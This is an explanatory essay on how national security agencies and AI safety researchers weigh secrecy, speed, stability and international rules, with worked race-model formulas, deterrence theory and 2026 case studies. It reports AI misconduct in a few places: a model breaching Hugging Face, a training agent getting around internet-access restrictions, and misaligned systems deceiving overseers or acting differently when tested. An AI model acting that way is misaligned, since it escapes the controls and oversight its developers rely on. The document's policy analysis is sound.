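# National security and AI safety: how the two weigh stability, secrecy, speed and international rules

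## What each side is trying to protect

Governments increasingly treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. The research field of AI safety studies how the same technology could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some people work in both fields, and the two sides share many concerns, but they prioritise different remedies. Security agencies, which here include a state's defence, intelligence and cyber bodies and their officials and advisers, tend to value a lead over rivals, early knowledge of new capabilities, and secrecy. AI safety researchers, who work in laboratories, universities, government institutes and non-profits, tend to value caution, open scrutiny, and international rules that bind every developer. Most of the disagreement is about frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at the time.

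A national security agency's job is to protect its country from hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Its officials answer to a president or prime minister and to legislators, who often hear from them in private, and they take the blame when an enemy surprises them. AI safety researchers answer to different people depending on where they work. Those in AI companies answer to an employer with a product to ship, those in non-profits to donors, and those in universities mainly to other researchers, whom they persuade by publishing. Many of them worry most that a system will fail or pursue something its makers never intended, which could do harm even without an enemy.

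Some public bodies work where national security and AI safety overlap. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests companies' models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology ministry, tests frontier models.

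Control of federal AI work has been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that two White House officials now co-manage CAISI (now called CAISSI). The same month, President Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead.

### Accidents and adversaries

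*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or setting. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can attach a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the computation, and a mismatch shows that noise has damaged something. But if an eavesdropper, Eve, changes the message and attaches a new checksum computed by the same rule, Bob notices nothing. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

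The case for secrecy depends partly on whether the threat is an accident or an adversary. Researchers who study accidents lose little by publishing, because no opponent can exploit what they reveal, and publishing lets more people examine the problem. Adversaries read published research and adapt to each fix, so a defender who explains the defences in public helps them.

In practice, though, the distinction is not always clear. Misuse, the deliberate use of a working model to do harm, involves an intelligent adversary, yet many safety researchers consider it part of their field. Misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, are even harder to classify. Nobody set out to create the danger, but a capable misaligned system might deceive its overseers and look for ways around their controls, so people would have to plan for it much as they would for a human adversary.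 Safety researchers most fear loss of control, in which AI systems act outside effective human direction and people cannot readily restore it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent recent shift in American policy from safety concerns, such as encoding human values in AI, to security concerns, such as protecting AI from cyberattack.

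### Relative and common gains

Agencies also judge outcomes differently. A state pursues absolute gains when it tries to become better off than before, and relative gains when it tries to gain more than the other party. The Open University's free course *China and the USA* explains why realist scholars of international politics focus on relative gains. They argue that no world government protects a state, so it must protect itself, and that today's trading partner may turn its new wealth into weapons. On this view, even a bargain that enriches both sides can fail, because each fears what the other will do with its share.

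A state's concern about a rival's gains can be modelled by scoring a measure as *a* − *r* × *b*, where *a* is what the measure is worth to the state, *b* is what it is worth to the rival, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how much the state minds the rival's gains. Suppose a pause in AI development makes a disaster for both countries less likely, and the lower risk is worth 10 to each. If both pause, the score is 10 − 10*r*, which is positive whenever *r* is below 1. If one country pauses alone, suppose the risk falls by the same amount, but that country loses an advantage worth 4 and the rival gains it. The pausing country's score is then 6 − 14*r*, which is negative once *r* exceeds about 0.43.

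The numbers are invented, but they show the difference between two disagreements that people often confuse. An official and a researcher may agree on how likely and how bad the disaster is, but disagree about pausing alone because they weigh the rival's gain differently. Or they may weigh the rival's gain the same way but disagree about the 10, which represents how likely and how bad the disaster is. An official who thinks loss of control is far-fetched would use a much smaller number, and no argument about international trust will change that.

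Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two actors, but that the effect weakens with more than two competitors. Cooperation on AI would therefore be harder if the contest is between the United States and China, which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call the two leading AI powers. It would be easier if other countries become significant competitors.

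### The disputed priorities

The word "stability" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Between states, strategic stability is a condition in which no rival has a strong reason to attack first or to rush its weapons programme. Little else matters as much among nuclear powers. The usual threat to this stability is the security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to feel safer, its rivals feel less safe, and they respond in kind. To calm a rival, a state often has to give up some secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory.

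For an AI system, stability means something different: the system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions, and people can still correct or stop it. Protecting this kind of stability means giving up some speed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns rules enforced through computing hardware, describes how a developer may be tempted to seek an advantage by interrupting its AI systems less often and using less computing power to supervise them.

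Early visibility means that a government sees what a model, or a rival's programme, can do before others have it. For models built at home, the usual tool is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. This gives time, perhaps weeks, to repair the software that hospitals and power companies run on. It also helps a government compare itself with rivals, and NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Such access also brings risk, and the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. One government's early look helps the public and other countries only if it tells them what it found.

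The best case for secrecy concerns model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training and runs on. A thief who copies them can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. Some test results are dangerous too, such as those on whether a model could help to build a biological weapon. But secrecy makes outside checking harder. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements between the US government and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, made no provision for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether the tests were any good. Lin and colleagues point out, however, that the transparency that helps engineers to debug a model may also show attackers where it is weak.

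Speed appeals to agencies because a capability developed first at home can go to defenders first. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that is right, defenders have less than a year to use any new advantage. There is also a safety argument for moving quickly on protections. The memo asks companies to reserve computing power for automated research on safety and defence, so that protections keep pace with capabilities. But a developer that fears a rival's release brings its own forward, which leaves less time for testing and more faults for users to find.

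A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, whether or not it is law. Norms take little effort to establish and can take hold long before anyone is ready for a treaty. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The weakness of norms is that a party that follows one while others ignore it puts itself at a disadvantage. Verification, which means checking that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised, can ease the fear of being the only one to comply. But inspectors need access, so verification requires giving up some secrecy.

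Multilateral oversight is scrutiny of AI development or use by several states together or by an international body. It addresses safety researchers' main worry, because a system that escapes control in one country can harm people in all of them, and national rules don't bind foreign developers. Security agencies also see the most to lose from it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that even joint safety research between rivals may advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, help the rival more than one's own side, leak secrets, or let a saboteur plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. They conclude that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be well suited to cooperation, but they don't claim to have settled which areas suit it best.

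Security thinkers are open to cooperation, but they tend to start with allies. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* proposes three overlapping circles: the core partners in a defensive coalition, the producers of AI, and the wider community concerned about the risks.

### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company trains a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and writes code to exploit them, better than nearly any human team. Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic judged the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release and gave access to selected defenders instead. Mozilla reported using Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Only three warranted an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI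 Vulnerability Storm"*. The raw count is therefore a poor measure of danger, and someone has to work out which flaws are serious.

An intelligence agency would want the model on a classified test network within days, with its safeguards off, to learn what it can do in attack as well as defence. It would also want the weights guarded and an estimate of when rivals will have a similar model. Rosen and Covino recommend work on both, including a dedicated effort to track adversaries' computing infrastructure and movements of technical talent. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, the NSA's director would decide whether the model counts as a covered frontier model, meaning that its cyber capability exceeds a classified threshold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also provides for a clearinghouse where government and industry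 validate flaws and decide which patches go out first.

The agency would then go through the list of flaws and ask to keep a few secret for its own operations. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, explained why in the White House's 2017 *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent*. He wrote that telling vendors about every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because adversaries will keep hunting for flaws whatever the United States does. He also thought it irresponsible to keep them all secret, and defended a process in which several departments weigh each flaw.

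A safety researcher would want people with no stake in the product to spend the month repeating the company's tests and adding some that a cyber agency might skip. The added tests would check whether the model breaks its operators' limits when that helps it finish a task, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, and whether the copies that the company already uses internally behave the same way. She would also want every serious flaw reported to the people who maintain the software, the methods published without the exploits, and no wider release until the safeguards had held up. She might well object to the company deciding any of this alone. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, argue that the makers' internal judgment alone should not govern a technology of this kind.

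The two lists conflict over the flaws that the agency wants to keep secret. Joyce argued, in part, that American disclosures would probably not close the holes adversaries were using, since nobody could see what the adversaries had found. That was plausible when small teams of experts searched by hand. It looks weaker once many parties can run similar models over the same code, because they will probably find many of the same flaws, and a flaw that others have found puts systems at home at risk. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already discovered new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If such models stay close behind the leading ones, a secret flaw loses its value quickly, and the agency has somewhat more reason to disclose it.

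The two sides largely agree on theft and misuse. Both want to secure model weights, keep criminals away from the models and give defenders a head start. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has authors from both camps, including people from RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped rank the field's needs, and the top-ranked need was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. That result is not very surprising, since the exercise was about security from the start. Some of the authors also disclose that they work for firms that could profit from the recommendations. Still, the agenda includes AI agents that attack the systems they run on, a concern of safety researchers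 that it describes in security engineering terms.

### Divisions within each camp, and the companies

Members of each community disagree among themselves. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) write about national security but reject a premise of much American security policy, that the danger grows with the computing power used to train frontier language models. They argue that an adversary can build a narrower system for a single task from specialised data and widely available hardware. They add that limits based on computing power are easy to renegotiate, which turns security policy into a proxy fight over industrial competitiveness. In their national security playbook, Rosen and Covino ask that CAISI test for loss of control. Many people belong to both communities, and a tester at CAISI or the UK AISI may do safety research and brief intelligence officials on the same day.

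Companies have their own interests. They earn money by releasing models and want government contracts and light regulation, but they also bear some of the blame if a model does serious harm. In September 2026 the heads of several AI firms, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the accord as a commitment to develop frontier systems safely while preserving the American technological advantage. Anthropic's prospectus for investors listed "existential risk to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. A company in that position can sincerely hold both communities' views, but it can also cite whichever view serves its commercial interests.

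### What the evidence can show

Formal models derive behaviour from stated assumptions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes one that combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the first-mover rewards of patent races. In that model, spending on safety can raise overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result proves that the effect can happen under the model's assumptions, but not that those assumptions fit Washington and Beijing. Theories of deterrence and inspection also reason from assumptions, though with fewer equations, and their conclusions depend on guesses about what each side can see and believes.

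Official texts are good evidence of what a government has promised or wants others to think, but weaker evidence of what it does. Surveys record the opinions of the people who chose to answer. Exercises come closer to showing how people behave, since participants have to decide under pressure, but the crisis is invented and mistakes have no real consequences for them.

Historical precedents show how states have acted when the stakes were real, but there are few of them, and those involving nuclear weapons are an imperfect guide because AI software is much easier to copy than a warhead. The American disputes of 2026 are the most direct evidence of what officials do when their priorities conflict with a developer's, but they come from one country in one year, and part of the record is classified. International agreements show what states have been willing to sign and, less often, whether they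 allowed anyone to check compliance.

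## Formal models of a race: what a lead, hostility and information do to caution

Many later models of an AI race extend or respond to *Racing to the Precipice*, an eight-page paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can gain ground by skimping on precautions. The model can represent both the remedy that security agencies prefer and the one that safety researchers prefer.

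### A lead divided by hostility

Each team has a capability *c*, meaning its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so added caution reduces its progress by an equal amount. The team with the highest score wins by building its AI first. Only the winner's *s* affects the outcome, because the winning AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

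A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds the rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Enmity is closely related to the weight *r* that a state puts on a rival's gains.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them the gap. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can stand aside and let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − gap. Its own safe win is worth 1, but the win is safe only with that lower probability, so overtaking is worth just under *s* − gap. The trailing team gains nothing by cutting corners as long as

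*s* − gap ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *s* ≤ gap/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. A safety level above gap/*e* would give the trailing team a reason to overtake, so the leader chooses gap/*e*, or 1 when gap/*e* is larger than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The trailing team gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stands aside. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so it would gain nothing. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the trailing team would get 0.3 by standing aside and nearly 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader can choose complete safety if the gap widens to 0.5 at the same enmity, but only 0.2 if the gap stays at 0.2 and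 enmity rises to 1.

Security agencies want to widen the gap, and advocates of norms want to lower the enmity, *e*. In the formula, doubling the gap raises safety as much as halving the enmity does. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, either change raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

A policy aimed at either the gap or enmity may well change the other. Suppose export controls widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but anger the rival, so that enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Safety stays at 0.4. If enmity instead rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the controls have made things worse. Conversely, sharing technology with a rival to win its trust may narrow the gap. Armstrong and colleagues took enmity as fixed, so their equations can't be used to estimate how large these side effects are.

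*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. By the formula, a risk that high would be normal among bitter rivals, because at an enmity of 1 the leader keeps the risk below 10 per cent only if the gap is above 0.9.

Some models reach bleaker results by changing the goals they assign to states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) scores a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone then always loses, and each side cuts its alignment work to the minimum. But the score contains no term for a disaster, so states in the model have no reason to slow down to avoid one. The main dispute is whether losing control is as bad for a state as losing the race, and governments cannot settle that with a formal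 model.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, cutting corners can decide it. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, not even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

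| Enmity *e* | Ceiling μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Whether private or public information is safer depends on the race. When each team knows only its own strength, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both teams know each other's strength as well as their own, the leader is reckless whenever the race is close. If skill varies widely, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so public information is more dangerous than private.

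This seems to be a limited argument for secrecy, and an awkward one for agencies that want to see a rival's programme early. The paper does not model the case an intelligence agency would like, in which one side sees the other's strength while hiding its own. The paper also notes that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The result also depends on the stronger score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, the leading state's chance of winning depends on its margin and on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. With a margin of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20. In the case they plotted, with enmity at 0.9, public information was the more dangerous condition only when *m* was above about 6. Below that,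 the benefit of states easing off when they learned they were far apart outweighed the danger of their learning that the race was close.

Their historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is a good example of secrecy causing a rush, but a weaker one of skimping on safety, because the race mainly increased the number of weapons.

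Decisiveness is hard to estimate for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises when people become confident about how to reach the goal and expect to reach it soon. If they are right, a government might reasonably welcome openness early on and come to fear it as the technology nears maturity.

Other recent work concerns what rivals know about each other's conduct during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.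 At moderate levels of risk, restraint survives only if that hidden period is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe one another properly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first.

Knowing a rival's strength can make a close race more reckless, but knowing whether the rival is keeping an agreement can make restraint possible. The same evidence often reveals both. A count of the chips in a data centre, for example, would show whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit and also how strong it is. To support restraint without making the race more reckless, inspectors would need checks that confirm compliance and reveal little else.

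More radical openness would remove the prize altogether. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considered an ideal case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead by hurrying, and the labs in the model slowed to the pace they would have chosen together. In the gap/*e* formula, by contrast, a gap of zero means no safety at all, because Armstrong's tied teams, unlike Gan's labs, can still break the tie by cutting corners. Gan grants that real releases come late and leave things out, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which is the objection an agency would raise first.

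### Whether a leader spends its lead on caution

The safety argument for staying ahead depends on the leader choosing caution when its lead is large enough to allow it. The leader in the model always does, because its only goal is to win safely. A real company also wants revenue, and a real government may want a bigger lead.

One experiment gives the formula some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would lose its earnings, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often,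 and those ahead chose it less often. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

I would not put much weight on the finding about leaders, though. -- 

The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both preregistered hypotheses failed, and the researchers found these patterns when they looked at the data afterwards. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would harm other people too.

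OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence, because a company near the front of the race delayed its own work. In August it changed its safety practices after finding that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring tools and a rule that staff must halt a run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads on hold for longer, until it could move them to more secure systems, and prioritized safety and alignment work.

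The second pause came after an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access on September 20. OpenAI stopped that run. It then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system against further attacks, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported. The halt lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

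Read strictly, gap/*e* predicts almost no caution between two closely matched rivals, because the gap between them is small. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Axios (2026) called the two leading AI labs, fit that description, yet OpenAI accepted some delay in August. Anthropic did not follow, arguing that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. A company will evidently accept some delay even when a rival keeps going.

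But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and in neither case had a leader decided in advance to use its lead for safety. Together they lasted only about 25 days, roughly a tenth of the seven to eight months by which Rosen and Covino estimate China trails the American frontier. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI may also adjust its safety standards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The race models predict much the same response to a rival's corner-cutting.

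The argument for a lead over China is incomplete, because the months-long lead belongs to the United States as a whole. No single company can use that time to slow down while a domestic competitor is only weeks behind, so somebody would have to slow all the American labs together.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off, because a rival's disaster would harm it anyway. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful result from the same model: if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rival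 labs also slow down when one does, but by less, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. He applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In his model, the accord leaves the race as fast as before because each lab still gains as much by hurrying.

Fudenberg and Koh found that the outcome can also depend on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk of disaster is low, their firms race, and when it is high enough, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. In one worked example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races on. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it makes slowing down a mistake.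 If the same leader expects its rival to slow down too, restraint is more profitable for both. In this range, a norm could encourage restraint without any penalty, because it would change what each firm expects. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states and looks for the cost thresholds at which pausing serves each one's own interest.

A wide lead may also make the trailing state less cautious. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a trailing state usually holds back from using a risky technology when hostility is moderate or when it is too weak to have much chance of winning. A capable and very hostile state gambles on the technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Agencies that hope to widen the gap would therefore want to know whether doing so will make a rival hold back or gamble.

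### One finish line, and the price of safety

In Armstrong's model, the race ends when somebody builds the first powerful AI, but AI development may not have such a moment. A company can be first to one capability and second to the next, and the runner-up's models stay in use and can still cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a version in which the loser's precautions affect safety as well as the winner's. The more the loser's precautions mattered, the more dangerous the race became, partly because each state bore the full burden of its own caution but got only part of the benefit.

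If the race has no finish line, both halves of the fraction, the lead and the enmity, probably shrink. A lead that lasts only a few months is a smaller gap, but losing also matters less when the race restarts every few months, so enmity in the model's sense should be lower. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the front-runner can use a temporary advantage to become permanently dominant. People who expect AI to speed up AI research tend to think it could, so for them the race does have a finish line, even if nobody can say where it is.

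The score *c* − *s* also assumes that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. If each unit instead reduces progress by *k* units, the same derivation gives a leader's safety of gap/(*k* × *e*). With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8, as much as doubling the lead would. Technical research that reduces how much precautions slow progress is therefore a third way to raise safety, and neither agencies nor safety researchers have much reason to oppose it.

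Some precautions take a lot of computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing load during development. But inadequate precautions can also slow a developer down. In September, a hole in OpenAI's containment held up its most advanced work for 11 days. At least some safety work saves as much time as it takes.

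Stafford and colleagues found that making a risky technology safer can tempt rivals to deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone, which cancels some or all of the gain in safety.

In a scenario modelled by Gan, slowing capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe far more than reserving computing power for safety research. The scenario, which is not a forecast, has racing labs taking 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research cuts that risk to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on capability research extends the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1 per cent. The size of the drop depends heavily on Gan's assumption that safety knowledge builds up month by month. Under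 other assumptions in the same model, going slower increases the risk because the labs spend longer running systems that are already hazardous. The value of a lead likewise depends on what people learn in the extra months it provides.

### Deregulating to win

Many politicians have concluded from the idea of a race that a country should give up safety oversight to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it is wrong even if national security is all that matters.

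He objects first that leads don't last, because AI is software and spreads quickly. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that dismantles its safeguards may therefore lose them permanently in exchange for a brief advantage. He also doubts that rules slow innovation much, since clear ones reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and he points to environmental standards that pushed carmakers towards new technology. Finally, he argues that deregulation itself creates security threats. In the near term it makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier, later it gives small groups access to help with biological weapons, and in the long term it encourages states to deploy systems they can't control.

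People who favour a lead have a good answer to the first point. Each advantage may fade, but a country that keeps producing new ones stays ahead. A gap of two per cent on a test can also mean a considerable lead in time, and Rosen and Covino's estimate came after the narrowing that Abiri describes. A lead doesn't have to be permanent to be useful, since even a few months give defenders a head start.

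They can add that an international safety treaty may not be achievable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that disputes the arms-race view, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calling the hope of such a treaty "fanciful". If he is right, rules that bind only one side narrow the gap between rivals without reducing their hostility.

This reply strongly supports keeping a lead but only weakly supports deregulation. In Armstrong's model, a team can take more precautions and still win if it has a lead in capability, such as better researchers, more chips or better ideas. A team that drops precautions to move faster raises its score by lowering its safety level, *s*, without widening that lead. It therefore gives up the safety that the lead was supposed to make possible. Someone who accepts the case for staying ahead can consistently support export controls,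 guarded model weights and strict rules for domestic labs. The difficulty is political, because the rivalry that justifies export controls and guarded weights is also the usual argument against strict domestic rules.

A leader can also trade part of its advantage. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the leader shares some of its other discoveries and the trailing state agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The deal works only if both sides want to keep it without outside enforcement. When the rewards of coming first are high, whether they can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

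## Theories of deterrence and inspection: when seeing a rival's programme steadies both sides

In the race models, what rivals know about each other is a given. Scholars of deterrence and arms control study how a state gets that knowledge, and whether it then feels safe enough to wait. Inspection can calm a state by showing that its rival is weaker or more restrained than it feared, but it can also show the state where to strike.

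### Attack, defence and telling them apart

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained that the security dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

In the long run, the advantage depends on cost. Suppose a state can offset each dollar of a rival's new forces by spending 50 cents. If the rival adds $100 million, the state needs to spend only $50 million to feel as safe as before. If the rival reacts in the same proportion, the next rounds cost $25 million and $12.5 million, and the two sides' total spending levels off at $200 million. If it takes $1.20 to offset each dollar, every round is larger than the last. In a crisis, the advantage depends on whether striking first is better than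 waiting. If it is, even a state that wants nothing from its neighbours may attack because it expects them to attack.

When states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and a state that buys the other kind gives warning of its plans. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
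|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but rivals can often both be safe |
| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning | Doubly stable |

Beliefs about these variables can matter more than the facts. In 1914 most European governments hurried to mobilise because they thought that attack had the advantage, when in fact trenches and machine guns favoured the defence.

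Nobody can defend a city against nuclear weapons, but Jervis argued that they have much the same effect as a strong defence, because an attacker expects destruction in return. This works only if enough weapons survive a first strike. Missiles on hidden submarines do, so their owner can wait, whereas a state with unprotected missiles has to fire them before they are destroyed.

Frontier AI's place in the table depends on how people use it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that attackers have the advantage in biological weapons, because a pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure. They say the same of attacks on power and water systems, whose operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years. They make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. The balance in cyberspace therefore depends partly on how quickly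 defenders repair flaws, which governments can influence.

Telling attack from defence is harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military users rely on much the same systems. A drone network that monitors crops could, with small changes, scout a battlefield.

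Vaynman and Volpe think policy could restore some of the difference between military and civilian systems. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to use separate hardware or carry technical markers. This would help only if armed forces couldn't secretly use the unmarked civilian version, and it is difficult to rule that out with software.

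For now, much of frontier AI seems to fall into the doubly dangerous category. Some strategists have concluded that states should make use of their vulnerability, as nuclear powers do.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

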